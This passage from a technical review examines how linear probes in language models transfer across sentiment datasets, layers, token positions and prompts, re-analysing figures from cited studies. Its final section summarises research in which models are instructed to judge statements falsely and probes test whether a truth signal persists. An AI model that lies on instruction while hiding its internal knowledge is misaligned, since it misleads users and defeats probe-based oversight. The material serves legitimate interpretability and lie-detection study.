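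Tigges and colleagues also used real film reviews, but only in causal tests of how changing the model's activations affected its output, so those results are not transfer scores.

### Emotion directions and sentiment labels

In the 2026 workshop paper *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues built a valence direction (valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) from emotion labels instead of sentiment labels. They used Reddit comments labelled with one of eight emotions and averaged the activations for each emotion in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Each emotion's direction is its mean activation minus the average of the other seven means. The valence direction is the average of the directions for joy, love, excitement and gratitude minus the average of those for sadness, anger, fear and disgust. They chose layer 14 in the smaller model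 and layer 18 in the larger one by how well the emotion directions classified emotions, without using sentiment labels.

They compared this valence direction with the difference-of-means directions from two sentiment datasets, SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and TweetEval (tweets). The raw cosine similarities were low. They then removed what they considered noise by running principal component analysis on neutral comments and projecting out the leading components that together explained at least half of the variance. At the chosen layers, they needed to remove only the first component, which explained over 99% of the variance in both models.

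| Model and dataset | Cosine, raw | Cosine, denoised | Probe accuracy, raw | Probe accuracy, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, SST-2 | 0.041 | 0.599 | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| 3B, SST-2 | 0.232 | 0.551 | 79.1% | 78.2% |
| 0.5B, TweetEval | 0.076 | 0.717 | 88.7% | 88.0% |
| 3B, TweetEval | 0.166 | 0.664 | 90.7% | 90.1% |

Denoising raised the cosine in every row, by a factor of nine or more in the smaller model. Accuracy fell slightly in every row, and AUROC changed by at most 0.006. For comparison, a probe on the full activation reached 89% to 93% accuracy, and probes on random directions reached 53% to 63%.

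The table's cosine and accuracy figures describe different probes, so they are not evidence that cosine similarity and transfer diverge. The cosine is for the valence direction, which combines the eight emotion directions with fixed, equal weights. The accuracy is for a logistic regression that takes a text's eight emotion scores as input and learns new weights for them from the sentiment labels of the same dataset, so it doesn't measure how well the unchanged valence direction classifies sentiment.

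This example shows why denoising barely affects the refitted probe. Suppose activations have two entries. The first has a standard deviation of 10 and no class gap, and the second has a standard deviation of 1 and a class gap of 2. The joy direction is (12, 1) and the sadness direction is (2, −1), so the valence direction, joy minus sadness, is (10, 2). Its cosine with the sentiment direction (0, 1) is only 0.20, and its AUROC is 0.51 because the first entry dominates its scores. But a regression on the joy and sadness scores can take joy minus six times sadness, which gives (0, 7). This cancels the first entry and raises the AUROC to 0.92. Denoising by removing the first entry raises the valence direction's cosine to 1 and its AUROC to 0.92, while the regression's AUROC stays at 0.92.

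Other results from Khan and colleagues are consistent with this. Before denoising, 41% to 59% of the sentiment direction's squared length already lay in the space spanned by the emotion directions, compared with about 1% or less for random directions. The square root of this share is the highest cosine that any weighted combination of the emotion directions could have with the sentiment direction, so the best combination of the raw directions could reach 0.64 to 0.77. Denoising barely changed that limit on SST-2 and raised it to about 0.8 on TweetEval. Its main effect was to bring the equally weighted combination closer to the limit.

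The covariance argument applies a little differently here than in the truth data, where many low-variance directions lowered the ordinary cosine without affecting the scores. Here one very high-variance direction lowers the cosine and probably also ruins the scores of any fixed probe that includes it. In support of this, denoising raised the mean AUROC of the emotion directions, used as fixed classifiers of emotion, from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger one. Denoising would probably have improved the fixed valence direction as a sentiment classifier too. If so, cosine and transfer would have risen together, and the flat accuracies mean only that a refitted probe did as well without denoising.

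It isn't clear what the loud component represents, but it could be text length. In many language models the first token has a very large activation, and averaging over tokens dilutes it more in longer texts.

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, tested an emotion-based direction on sentiment without refitting it. Radwan wrote about 50 short paragraphs for each of nine emotion categories (one of them neutral), averaged the last-token activations within each category and took the direction along which the nine averages varied most. This method used no sentiment labels. On SST-2, the direction had an AUROC of 0.772 at layer 20 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while a probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences scored 0.828 at that layer. In Qwen3-8B, the direction was at chance in the middle layers but reached 0.787 at layer 31 after a search over five layers.

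Radwan describes the Llama result as 93% of supervised performance, but it is 83% if we count only the margin over chance. The supervised probe used for this comparison is also weak. Khan and colleagues' full-activation probe scored 0.959 on SST-2 in a model with a sixteenth of the parameters, perhaps because they averaged over all tokens instead of using only the last one. If a better probe on the Llama model also reached about 0.96, the emotion direction would recover about 59% of the margin over chance. That is still good for a direction built without sentiment labels, but far from enough to replace a trained probe.

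### Emotion centroids in synthetic and human-written text

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, asked whether emotion directions from synthetic text match those from human-written text. Their synthetic dataset rewrites neutral sentences in several emotions, so that emotion is the main difference. They compared it with eight human-written datasets, including Reddit comments, news headlines, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. For each emotion, they computed the cosine between its centroid (mean activation) in the synthetic data and in a human-written dataset.

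The average cosines ranged from 0.83 to 0.94 across five models, with little difference between English and other languages. These numbers need to be compared with the cosines between mismatched emotions, such as joy in one dataset and sadness in another. A cosine of 0.9 for matching emotions would mean little if mismatched ones had 0.85. If a large component is common to all text, as in Khan and colleagues' models, any two centroids can have a high cosine unless one first subtracts each dataset's mean.

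Probe accuracy was much lower, averaging 0.39 to 0.47. Reichman and colleagues trained linear classifiers on activations projected into the emotion space of the synthetic data, tested them on the human-written datasets, and described the result as generalisation from one domain to another. Guessing among nine emotions, the maximum, would give an accuracy of about 0.11. The scores are above chance on most datasets, but well below what a cosine of 0.9 might lead one to expect.

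On English text, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B has a higher cosine than the base version (0.93 against 0.84), and it also has a higher average accuracy (0.50 against 0.44) if EmoEvent, a set of tweets, is left out. With EmoEvent included, the tuned model's accuracy is lower (0.40 against 0.47). On that dataset, the base model scores 0.55 and the tuned model 0.11, which is the chance level for nine emotions. Three of the other models also score 0.11 there, on both the English and the Spanish tweets. A mismatch between label sets seems more likely than four models failing by the same amount in two languages.

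Reichman and colleagues also ran a control with grade-school arithmetic problems, but only for the distances between activations, not the cosines. One distance measure was far worse for arithmetic than for emotional text. On another, stress-2, arithmetic scored 0.28 in the tuned Llama model, better than the 0.36 for news headlines, so a good stress-2 score doesn't show that two datasets represent emotion in the same way.

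### From one kind of review to another

The most direct test of a stable sentiment direction would train a linear probe on one kind of review, test it on another, and report both the cosine and the accuracy. Such tests are rare, even in work from 2025 and 2026. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte include sentiment among their general language tasks, but they pool it with tasks such as topic classification when fitting.

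In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) trained a sentiment classifier on Yelp and Amazon reviews and tested it on SST-2 and on sentences from financial news. They used fixed embeddings (one vector per text) from Qwen3 embedding models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and from two older models. This is close to a test of how well a linear probe's accuracy transfers, but the classifier is a small neural network, so it has no single weight vector to compare by cosine.

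The classifier was scored with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the two classes. It scored 0.85 to 0.91 on SST-2, compared with 0.89 to 0.98 on the review sites themselves. Adapting the classifier with unlabelled target data made no difference on SST-2. On financial news, the unadapted classifier scored 0.309 with the smallest Qwen model, 0.632 with the middle one and 0.421 with the largest. FinBERT, a model trained on financial text, scored 0.902.

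The financial test has only 93 examples, of which 61% are positive. Labelling everything positive would give a macro F1 of 0.38, and labelling everything negative 0.28, so the classifier that scored 0.309 seems to give nearly every sentence the same label. The cause may be a shift in the classifier's outputs that leaves the AUROC intact. The adaptation methods try to remove such shifts, and two of them together raised the macro F1 to 0.637. However, they adapted on the test examples themselves, without labels.

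Khan and colleagues tested transfer to product reviews with a linear classifier that takes the eight emotion scores and the model's own margin, which is how much more probable "positive" is than "negative" as the model's answer. They trained the classifier on SST-2 or TweetEval and applied it unchanged to 20,000 Amazon reviews. With the raw emotion scores, accuracy was 92.7% to 95.9%. The model alone, with no classifier, already scored 92.1% to 94.7%, so the useful measure is how much the emotion scores add to a classifier that uses only the margin.

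| Training data | Model | Gain on the training domain (points) | Gain on Amazon reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.5B | +1.04 | +1.58 |
| SST-2 | 3B | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| TweetEval | 0.5B | +6.26 | +0.52 |
| TweetEval | 3B | +1.55 | −0.30 |

The smaller model's classifier transferred to product reviews when trained on film reviews, but mostly didn't when trained on tweets. However, the margin alone was already better on Amazon reviews than on tweets, so there was less to gain on Amazon reviews. Khan and colleagues' cosines compare emotion with sentiment within one dataset, so they can't show whether sentiment directions are similar across film reviews, tweets and product reviews.

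### Does sentiment transfer more evenly than truth?

Sentiment probes probably transfer between similar kinds of text. Classifiers trained on restaurant and product reviews worked on film reviews, and none of the domain transfers above reversed the labels as clearly as the truth probes did on negated statements. There is too little evidence to say whether sentiment probes transfer more widely. Truth researchers have published full transfer matrices, with probes trained on the target dataset on the diagonal. Most sentiment results cover only a single pair of training and test datasets. They come from different models and classifiers, and often lack a comparable probe trained on the target dataset.

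The tests also differ in difficulty. Restaurant and film reviews share many words of praise and complaint, so a text-only baseline trained on one would probably do well on the other, and good transfer between them is weak evidence about the model's internal directions. The balanced countries in Marks and Tegmark's cities data largely rule out such word cues. Financial news is harder because words that usually signal sentiment can mislead. "Losses fell" is good news, but both words usually sound negative, so a sentiment probe that relies on individual words could misclassify it.

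*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces the influence of topic by pairing positive and negative texts about the same event, written in the same tone or for the same audience. It separates a shared sentiment direction from structure that changes with tone and audience. This resembles the mixture of general and domain-specific directions that Ying and colleagues propose for truth. If sentiment has the same structure, its apparent advantage over truth may be mostly because researchers tested it on more similar datasets.

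## Training at one layer and testing at another

The truth and sentiment studies trained and tested each probe at the same layer, even when they repeated this at every layer. Such a sweep shows where probes can detect a concept, but not whether a probe trained at layer 10 would still work at layer 20. Testing this requires training a probe at each layer and applying it unchanged at every layer. The scores form a matrix with training layers as rows and test layers as columns, and the diagonal contains the results of the ordinary layer sweep.

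### A method from brain recordings

The design comes from neuroscience. King and Dehaene (2014) described it in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* for EEG and MEG, which record the brain's electrical and magnetic signals many times a second. Their method, temporal generalisation, trains a classifier on the readings from one moment after a stimulus and tests it at all other moments. In one experiment, people heard four identical sounds and then a fifth that either matched or differed. Classifiers could tell the two cases apart from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after the sound, but each worked only near the moment it was trained on, so the brain's response seems to pass through a series of different activity patterns. When classifiers had to distinguish rare melodies from frequent ones, one trained at any point in the late response worked throughout it, which suggests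 a single stable pattern.

King and Dehaene also simulated a sustained signal, a chain of different signals, and a signal that stops and comes back. All three gave the same scores on the diagonal and differed only in the other cells.

The method also applies to the residual stream. Unlike a brain signal, which can fade on its own, the residual stream is a running sum. The gap between the class means at layer 20 is the gap at layer 10 plus whatever gaps layers 11 to 20 add. The gap from layer 10 therefore remains unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

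The invented AUROCs below illustrate three patterns. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and each probe is the best one for its own layer.

| Pattern | Trained at | Tested at layer 10 | Tested at layer 20 | Tested at layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square block | Layer 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| | Layer 20 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| | Layer 30 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Narrow diagonal | Layer 10 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
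| | Layer 20 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| | Layer 30 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Asymmetric triangle | Layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| | Layer 20 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Layer 30 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

In the square block, the class gap is 3 in the same direction at every layer, so a probe trained at any layer works at all the others. In the narrow diagonal, the gap is also 3 at every layer, but its direction changes. The cosine between the gap directions is 0.3 for layers 10 and 20, 0.3 for layers 20 and 30, and 0 for layers 10 and 30. A layer sweep would give 0.98 at every layer in both cases.

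The triangle appears because the model adds new gaps at later layers and keeps the old ones. The gap at layer 10 is 1.5. By layer 20 the model has added a gap of 4 in a new direction, and by layer 30 another of 12. The layer-10 probe works equally well at all three layers because its gap remains. The layer-30 probe relies mostly on a gap that doesn't exist yet at layer 10, so its accuracy there is close to chance.

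Asymmetry can also come from the quality of the training data. King and Dehaene point out that a classifier trained on a clean signal and tested on a noisy one does better than one trained on the noisy signal and tested on the clean one. If a concept is easy to read at layer 15 and barely readable at layer 30, a layer-30 probe has poor weights and will do badly at other layers even if the concept's direction is the same there.

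A fitted probe has weights that cancel noise as well as weights that pick up the class gap. The earlier example with the probe (1, 0.2) showed that a noise-cancelling weight can ruin transfer even when the class gap is the same in both places. A narrow diagonal in a language model, where each probe works at its own layer and fails at the other's, is therefore not enough to show that the layers represent the concept differently. *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events at Each Instant* gives the usual reading of this pattern for decoders trained at different times, which is that the active populations of neurons differ significantly.

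### Scale, offset and direction

Between two layers, activations can grow or shrink, their mean can shift, and the direction between the class means can rotate. Suppose that at the source layer the two classes have mean scores of 2.5 and 5.5 along the probe, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 4. The table shows how each change alone affects the probe at a later layer. "Centring" means subtracting each layer's own mean activation, and "scaling" means also dividing each entry by its standard deviation at that layer.

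| Change at the later layer | Accuracy, unadjusted | Accuracy, centred | Accuracy, centred and scaled | AUROC, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 93% | 93% | 0.98 |
| All activations double | 65% | 93% | 93% | 0.98 |
| The mean moves by 5 along the probe | 50% | 93% | 93% | 0.98 |
| One noisy entry with a small weight becomes 100 times as large | 53% | 53% | 93% | 0.54 |
| The class gap turns by 60 degrees | 77% | 77% | 77% | 0.86 |

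Doubling and moving the mean affect only the threshold, so centring fixes the failures they cause. The noisy entry also worsens the ranking, and only scaling each entry fixes that, bringing the AUROC back up to 0.98. If the probe still does badly after centring and scaling, the remaining possible causes are a change in the direction of the gap and a change in how noise is correlated between entries.

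Centring assumes that the activations at both layers have the same mix of classes. This is automatically true when they come from the same sentences. If the later layer's mean came from a set with 90% positives, it would lie close to the positive class, and centring would put the threshold there too. In the example, only about 62% of the positives would then score above the threshold.

One can also learn a linear map from one layer's activations to another's and use it to move a probe. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses such a map between models of different sizes, learned from 2,000 unlabelled texts. A sentiment probe moved with it scored 0.875, compared with 0.885 for a probe trained directly on the target model. Because a learned map can undo a rotation, successful transfer shows that the two sets of activations hold the same information in a linearly related form, but not that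 the direction is stable.

### A late-layer probe on Greek word order

Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, tested probes for Greek word order across every pair of training and test layers in Llama-Krikri-8B-Base, a model for Greek and English. Greek marks the subject and object of a verb with case endings, so a relative clause such as "that the student likes" can put the subject before or after the verb without changing the meaning. The paper calls the subject-first order canonical. The team made 128 sentences from templates and trained logistic probes to tell the two orders apart.

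For each sentence and layer, Zacharopoulos and colleagues reduced the activations after the start of the relative clause to four numbers: their mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis. The probes took these numbers as input instead of the activation vectors, so each probe had only four weights.

Between about layers 5 and 19, a probe trained at one layer generally worked at the others, which is the square-block pattern. In the last layers, probes were close to chance. A single probe was also trained on pooled data from layers 20 to 31 and tested on each of layers 0 to 19. Its AUROC was significantly below 0.5 over a run of early layers, where it labelled 99.3% of the non-canonical sentences canonical. Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that late layers recode word-order information towards the canonical form rather than simply losing it.

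The 99.3% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the same probe also labelled 98.0% of the canonical sentences canonical. Its accuracy was 49.3%, about what it would get by giving every sentence the same label. A pure reversal with a well-placed threshold would have made the probe label most canonical sentences non-canonical. A change of scale or offset produces scores that all fall on one side of the threshold, as in the table above. Zacharopoulos and colleagues normalised the four statistics with a median and a measure of spread, but they don't say whether they did so separately for each layer. If they computed the constants from the pooled late layers, early-layer inputs could easily fall outside the range on which they trained the probe.

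AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the value below 0.5 means the ranking reversed too. Zacharopoulos and colleagues link this to the probe weights, which change from mostly positive to mostly negative around layer 22. This fits a reversal, but the probes there are approaching chance, and weights fitted to a weak signal are unreliable. The pooled training set also includes layers on both sides of the sign change.

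The significance test compares the AUROC with 0.5, so it shows that the reversal is consistent across sentences but not that it is specific to this probe. Random directions produced very low scores in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, and with only four inputs, random weights could easily give a stable score well below 0.5. The reversal also appeared with 1,024 sentences and in two other Greek-tuned models. The results from the other models are better evidence, because random weights would be unlikely to reverse in every model.

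The study gives reasonable evidence that the early and middle layers share a format that the late layers don't use. Testing whether the late format is a reversed version of the early one would require per-layer centring, full activation vectors and a comparison with random directions.

### The tuned lens

An older experiment measured layer transfer for next-token prediction instead of a concept. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, takes the part of a model that turns the last layer's activation into next-token probabilities and applies it unchanged to earlier layers. It gives poor results in several models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction at more than half the layers was often the input token.

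In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) attributed the failures to the kinds of change in the table above. The updates that later layers add are not zero on average, so skipping them leaves an offset. The covariance of the activations also drifts with depth, and a few entries with very high variance appear at some layers and not at others. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a translator for each layer, which multiplies the activation by a matrix to correct the drift and adds a constant vector to correct the offset before the model's usual output step.

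They then used each layer's translator unchanged at other layers of Pythia 12B and measured how much its prediction loss rose, which they call the transfer penalty. The penalty was mostly small, especially between neighbouring layers. It tended to be smaller when the two layers' covariance matrices were more similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Comparing covariance matrices requires no labels, so this is a modest version of the forecast of transfer from unlabelled data that Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte hoped for. However, similarity and transfer both decline as layers get further apart, so distance alone could account for much of the correlation.

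The penalties were larger when translators trained at layer 5 or later, where two very high-variance entries are present, were tested at layers without those entries than when the transfer went the other way. This asymmetry may be partly due to how Belrose and colleagues define the penalty. They compare a translator's loss at the new layer with its loss at the layer where it was trained, not with the loss of the translator trained at the new layer. Early activations carry less information about the next token, so even a perfect translator would show a penalty when moved to an earlier layer.

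### How far directions turn with depth

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026; second version August 2026) has the most extensive measurements of the angles between a concept's directions at different layers. Henry studied 17 concepts, including sentiment, deception and negation, in 29 base models, for a total of 493 concept-model combinations. Each concept had about 250 pairs of sentences, one that expressed the concept and one that did not. At every layer, Henry computed the difference-of-means direction from the last token's activations.

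Class separation rises and falls with depth, and Henry divides each network into segments at the low points. A concept has 2.21 segments per model on average. Within each segment, Henry computes the cosine between the concept's directions at the first and last layers. The mean cosine over the 493 pairs was 0.285, and 91.5% of pairs had a cosine below 0.5.

Sampling noise can lower a cosine even if the direction doesn't change between layers. To measure this effect, Henry split the sentence pairs in half, computed a direction from each half at the same layer, and compared the two. Over seven models their cosine averaged 0.970, which Henry calls the noise floor and which is far above 0.285. But Henry measured the noise floor at the layer where the classes separate best, while a segment starts at a layer where they separate badly and the estimated direction is noisier.

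If two independent estimates of a direction have a cosine of *r* (their reliability), each has a cosine of roughly √*r* with the true direction. If the true direction were the same at two layers with reliabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, the estimates from those layers would therefore have a cosine of about √(*r*₁*r*₂). The reliability at the last layer is 0.97, so noise alone would explain the cosine of 0.285 between the first and last layers only if the reliability at the first layer were about 0.08. That is possible for a concept barely present there, but unlikely as an average over 493 pairs.

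The average of 0.285 also depends on how the method divides the network into segments. A direction has fewer layers in which to rotate in a short segment, and the cosine correlates at −0.53 with the number of layers in a segment. Averaging over all segments equally, instead of over concept–model pairs, gives 0.342. The largest change between two adjacent layers depends much less on segment length. The cosine between the directions at that step averaged 0.62.

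Henry takes the absolute value of every cosine, so a direction that turned by 180 degrees looks the same as one that hadn't moved. Henry's reason is that the sign depends only on which class is labeled positive. But swapping the labels flips the directions at both layers and leaves their cosine unchanged, so the sign is informative. For difference-of-means probes, the cosine has the same sign as the dot product of the source direction and the difference between the target layer's class means, so a negative cosine means an AUROC below 0.5 on transfer. Henry's figures would not show a reversal like the one Zacharopoulos and colleagues propose.

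If directions turn within a segment and then settle, the layer just after the segment should be a good place to take a probe. Henry tested this by removing the direction from the activations and measuring how much class separation remained at the last layer. Removal just after a segment did more damage than removal at the peak of separation in 69.2% of pairs. However, the layer after the segment is always at least as deep as the peak. Compared with removal at control layers of matched depth, one for each segment, removal just after the segment did more damage in only 53.3% of pairs, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.456). The advantage over the peak therefore seems to come from depth, not from the direction having settled.

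The first version of the paper reported that settling added 32.5 percentage points of suppression beyond depth. The second version withdraws this claim because the control removed the direction at only one layer, while the method under test removed it at one layer per segment. It also withdraws the claim that the direction stays stable from where it settles to the output, because Henry had compared it only with the direction at the next layer. For 45% of segments, that comparison was between the last layer and itself, which gave a cosine of 1. Excluding those segments lowers the mean cosine from 0.906 to 0.828.

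### What a cosine of 0.285 means for transfer

When noise is equal in all directions, the angle between two probes determines how much of the separation one keeps when tested where the other was trained. If the probe trained at the end of a segment has an AUROC of 0.983, the probe trained at the start would have an AUROC of about 0.73 at the end. Two quite different histories give this same result, because the cosine between the two probes is 0.285 in both.

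| | Start probe at start | Start probe at end | End probe at start | End probe at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Growth | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.98 |

In the replacement row, the class gap is 3 at both layers but changes direction between them, so the start probe scores much lower at the end layer. In the growth row, the gap at the start is only 0.86, and later layers preserve it while adding a perpendicular gap 3.4 times as large. The start probe therefore scores 0.73 at both layers. The cosine is as low as in the replacement row, even though the original gap has not rotated.

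Growth could plausibly explain at least some of Henry's figures, since segments begin at low points of separation and the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote. The cosine alone can't distinguish growth from replacement, but a transfer matrix would, through the start probe's score at the layer where it was trained and the difference between the two off-diagonal cells.

Real noise isn't equal in all directions, so 0.73 is only a reference point. For difference-of-means probes, the start probe's signal-to-noise ratio, as a fraction of the end probe's, is the cosine times the spread along the end direction divided by the spread along the start direction. If the start direction has half the spread of the end direction, the AUROC is 0.89 instead of 0.73. If it has twice the spread, the AUROC is 0.62. To match the end probe, it would need 3.5 times less spread. Ying and colleagues found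 that the ordinary cosine was also a poor guide to transfer between datasets.

Nobody seems to have tested the prediction on Henry's directions. The rotation analysis measures only angles, and the main experiments remove directions from activations instead of using them to classify. Henry's results for gemma-2-2b suggest that angles are a poor guide to how well a probe will classify. Two estimates of the same direction, from different halves of the data at the same layer, had a cosine of only 0.62 to 0.90, yet a probe trained on one half classified the other half with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999.

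The closest test is in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, which reports a cosine matrix and a transfer matrix for the same probes. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, scored each task by how often the model preferred it, and trained linear probes at 20 layers to predict that score. They measured transfer by the correlation between predicted and actual scores, which, like AUROC, is unaffected by a change in the scale or offset of the predictions.

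The cosine and transfer matrices agree. Probes from layers 29 to 59 had cosines of at least 0.5 with one another, and probes from about layer 26 onwards worked nearly as well at one another's layers as at their own. Probes from layers 2 to 17 were almost perpendicular to the late ones, and neither group transferred well to the other's layers. The paper describes the result as a single axis that stays stable across most of the network. That description is generous, because the stable block covers only about half of the model's depth. Probes at layer 2 predicted the scores with a correlation of about 0.6, so the early layers hold usable information along a different direction from the late probes. The paper compares the matrices as heat maps and doesn't fit one to the other, so it is still unclear how much transfer to expect at a cosine of 0.3.

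### Truth and sentiment

There seems to be no published matrix of training layers against test layers for truth or sentiment. Poulis and colleagues, for truth, and Tigges and colleagues, for sentiment, report only the diagonal, where the probe is trained and tested at the same layer. Applying the existing probes to the activations already collected would fill in the other cells.

The choice of test data would matter as much as the layers. Affirmative statements about cities can't distinguish a probe for truth from one for whether the city and country belong together, so the matrix could show high accuracy for every pair of layers even if early and late probes detect different things. Negated statements would separate them. The layer-7 probe ranks negated statements backwards at its own layer, whereas the model's truth direction at layer 20 handles negation correctly. If the layer-7 probe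 still ranked negated statements backwards when applied at layer 20, the feature for belonging together would have survived in the residual stream alongside truth. If it ranked them correctly, later layers would have written truth along the direction that the earlier feature used.

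## Changing the token position, the prompt, the language or the model

Researchers can usually apply one probe unchanged to activations from the same layer across different tokens, prompts, languages or versions of a model. Full transfer matrices are rarer for these changes than for datasets, and some results that look like transfer compare probes trained separately in each setting.

### Which tokens a probe takes as input

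There are three common ways to train a probe on texts that each have one label. A last-token probe uses the activation at the final token, often a full stop, because that activation can depend on every earlier word. An averaged probe uses the mean activation over all tokens. An all-token probe uses each token as a separate training example with the label of the whole text.

A probe's score is a weighted sum, so its score on an averaged activation equals the average of its scores on the individual tokens. Suppose a text has 16 tokens, the noise at each token is independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the class gap is 1 at every token that carries the concept. If all 16 carry it, averaging keeps the gap at 1 and cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 1/4, which gives an SNR of 4 and an AUROC of 0.998. If only the last token carries it, averaging shrinks the gap to 1/16, so the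 SNR is 0.25 and the AUROC is 0.57. A last-token probe has an AUROC of 0.76 in both cases. Averaging therefore beats the last-token probe here only if more than four of the 16 tokens carry the concept. Averaging helps less in real text because the noise isn't independent. For example, all the tokens in a passage about chemistry share some topic features.

All-token training also labels tokens that come before the concept is present. "The city of Paris is in" can begin a true or a false statement, so its tokens get a truth label before the next word settles which it is. For difference-of-means probes, training on all tokens gives the same direction as training on each text's average activation if all texts have the same length, because the class means are equal. Logistic regression and LDA can give different directions, because single tokens are noisier than averages and their noise has a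 different shape.

When Ying and colleagues compared the three options, they tested every probe on averaged activations. The last-token probes, unlike the averaged probes, therefore had to transfer to a new kind of input, which may partly explain why averaging performed best.

### Grammar errors at the critical word and at the end of the sentence

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) trained probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They used BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one small respect, with a separate dataset for each type of error. In the pair "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", the critical word is the verb, where the error becomes clear.

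For 40 of the datasets, they fitted difference-of-means probes to the last hidden layer at three positions: the token before the critical word, the critical word itself and the punctuation mark at the end. They tested each probe on all 40 datasets at the position where they had trained it. They counted a probe as successful if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes trained on shuffled labels, and at least five points higher on average.

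Probes at the token before the critical word did not detect errors, as expected, since no error had occurred yet. Probes at the critical word and the final token often worked on other grammatical phenomena, but they were more accurate on the one they were trained on, by an average of 14.0% and 6.64% respectively. Excluding tests on the training phenomenon lowered the share of successful probes by only 4.06% at the critical word and 2.20% at the final token.

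The final token thus seems better for transfer, and more probes succeeded there, but the successful probes were more accurate at the critical word. Transfer may be better at the final token because activations at the critical word still hold details of the particular error, such as a wrong verb ending or pronoun, while those at the final punctuation mark hold something closer to a general judgment. Accuracy was also higher between datasets with similar sentence lengths and vocabularies, but it stayed well above chance after Li and Kim statistically removed these effects.

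These results show how well probes transfer between phenomena at each of two positions, but not whether a probe trained at one position works at the other. King and Dehaene's design for brain recordings would test this directly, by training a probe at each position and testing it at every position. There is less reason to expect transfer between positions than between neighbouring layers, because information reaches a later token only through attention heads, which multiply it by learned matrices and could write it in a different direction.

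### Asking the model whether a statement is correct

Poulis and colleagues kept each statement the same and changed the prompt around it. In the plain version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received only the statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France." In the instructed version, "Is the following correct?" came before the statement and "Answer:" came after it. The statements covered simple facts about cities (including negations and pairs joined by "and"), counting tasks such as how many cities in a list are in France, and equations with one to three operations.

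The probes trained on the plain and instructed versions had low cosine similarity in the early and middle layers, and for the simple facts they were almost perpendicular. When Poulis and colleagues applied the plain probes to instructed activations, the AUROC for single facts and their negations dropped sharply only at certain layers, so at other layers the probes seem to have transferred fairly well despite their low cosine similarity. The drop in AUROC was consistently large for the counting tasks and moderate for arithmetic.

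The control prompts suggest that much of the change in angle comes from the token position. Keeping the question but removing "Answer" from the end gave directions highly aligned with those from plain statements. Changing the final colon to a full stop made almost no difference. Putting a meaningless sentence before the statement and "Answer:" after it also gave low cosines with the plain probes in most layers, though not as low as the real question did. With "Answer:" at the end, the probe takes its activation from a token after the statement, where the model is about to reply. Without it, the activation comes from the full stop that ends the statement, as in the plain version.

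The question itself still changed transfer between tasks, while the control prompts mostly didn't. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation equations had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the simple factual tasks without instructions and 1.0 with them. For two-operation equations, transfer was weak without instructions and reached 0.96 with them. So the instruction reduced transfer between prompts but improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. This benefit varied between models, and in the Gemma models it appeared mainly for probes trained on counting tasks.

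### Instructions to deceive

A stronger instruction can reverse the model's answers. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge statements as "True" or "False" under a truthful prompt, a neutral prompt, or a deceptive prompt that told them to assess each statement incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 97% of affirmative statements correctly under the truthful prompt and 10% under the deceptive one.

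Long and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the instructed answer from the activation just before the model's reply. The probes were accurate under all three prompts, and accuracy peaked near layer 14 in the Llama model and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They conclude that the factual signal remains and that the model produces the lie later, when it selects its output token.

Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the three prompts, so high accuracy under all of them doesn't establish that the model has a stable truth direction. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is "False" for every true statement and "True" for every false one, so the labels are the truth labels swapped. Swapping all the labels flips the sign of the fitted probe and leaves its accuracy unchanged. The model may therefore keep a stable truth direction, from which the deceptive-prompt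 probe differs only in sign, or it may have a direction for the answer it is about to give, which reverses relative to truth under the deceptive prompt.

Testing the truthful-prompt probe, unchanged, on deceptive-prompt activations would show whether it had found a stable truth direction or a direction for the upcoming answer. Scored against the truth labels, a truth direction would give an AUROC near 1 and an upcoming-answer direction would give one near 0. If a single probe did predict the instructed answer under every prompt, as Long and colleagues suggest, that would favour the upcoming-answer explanation.

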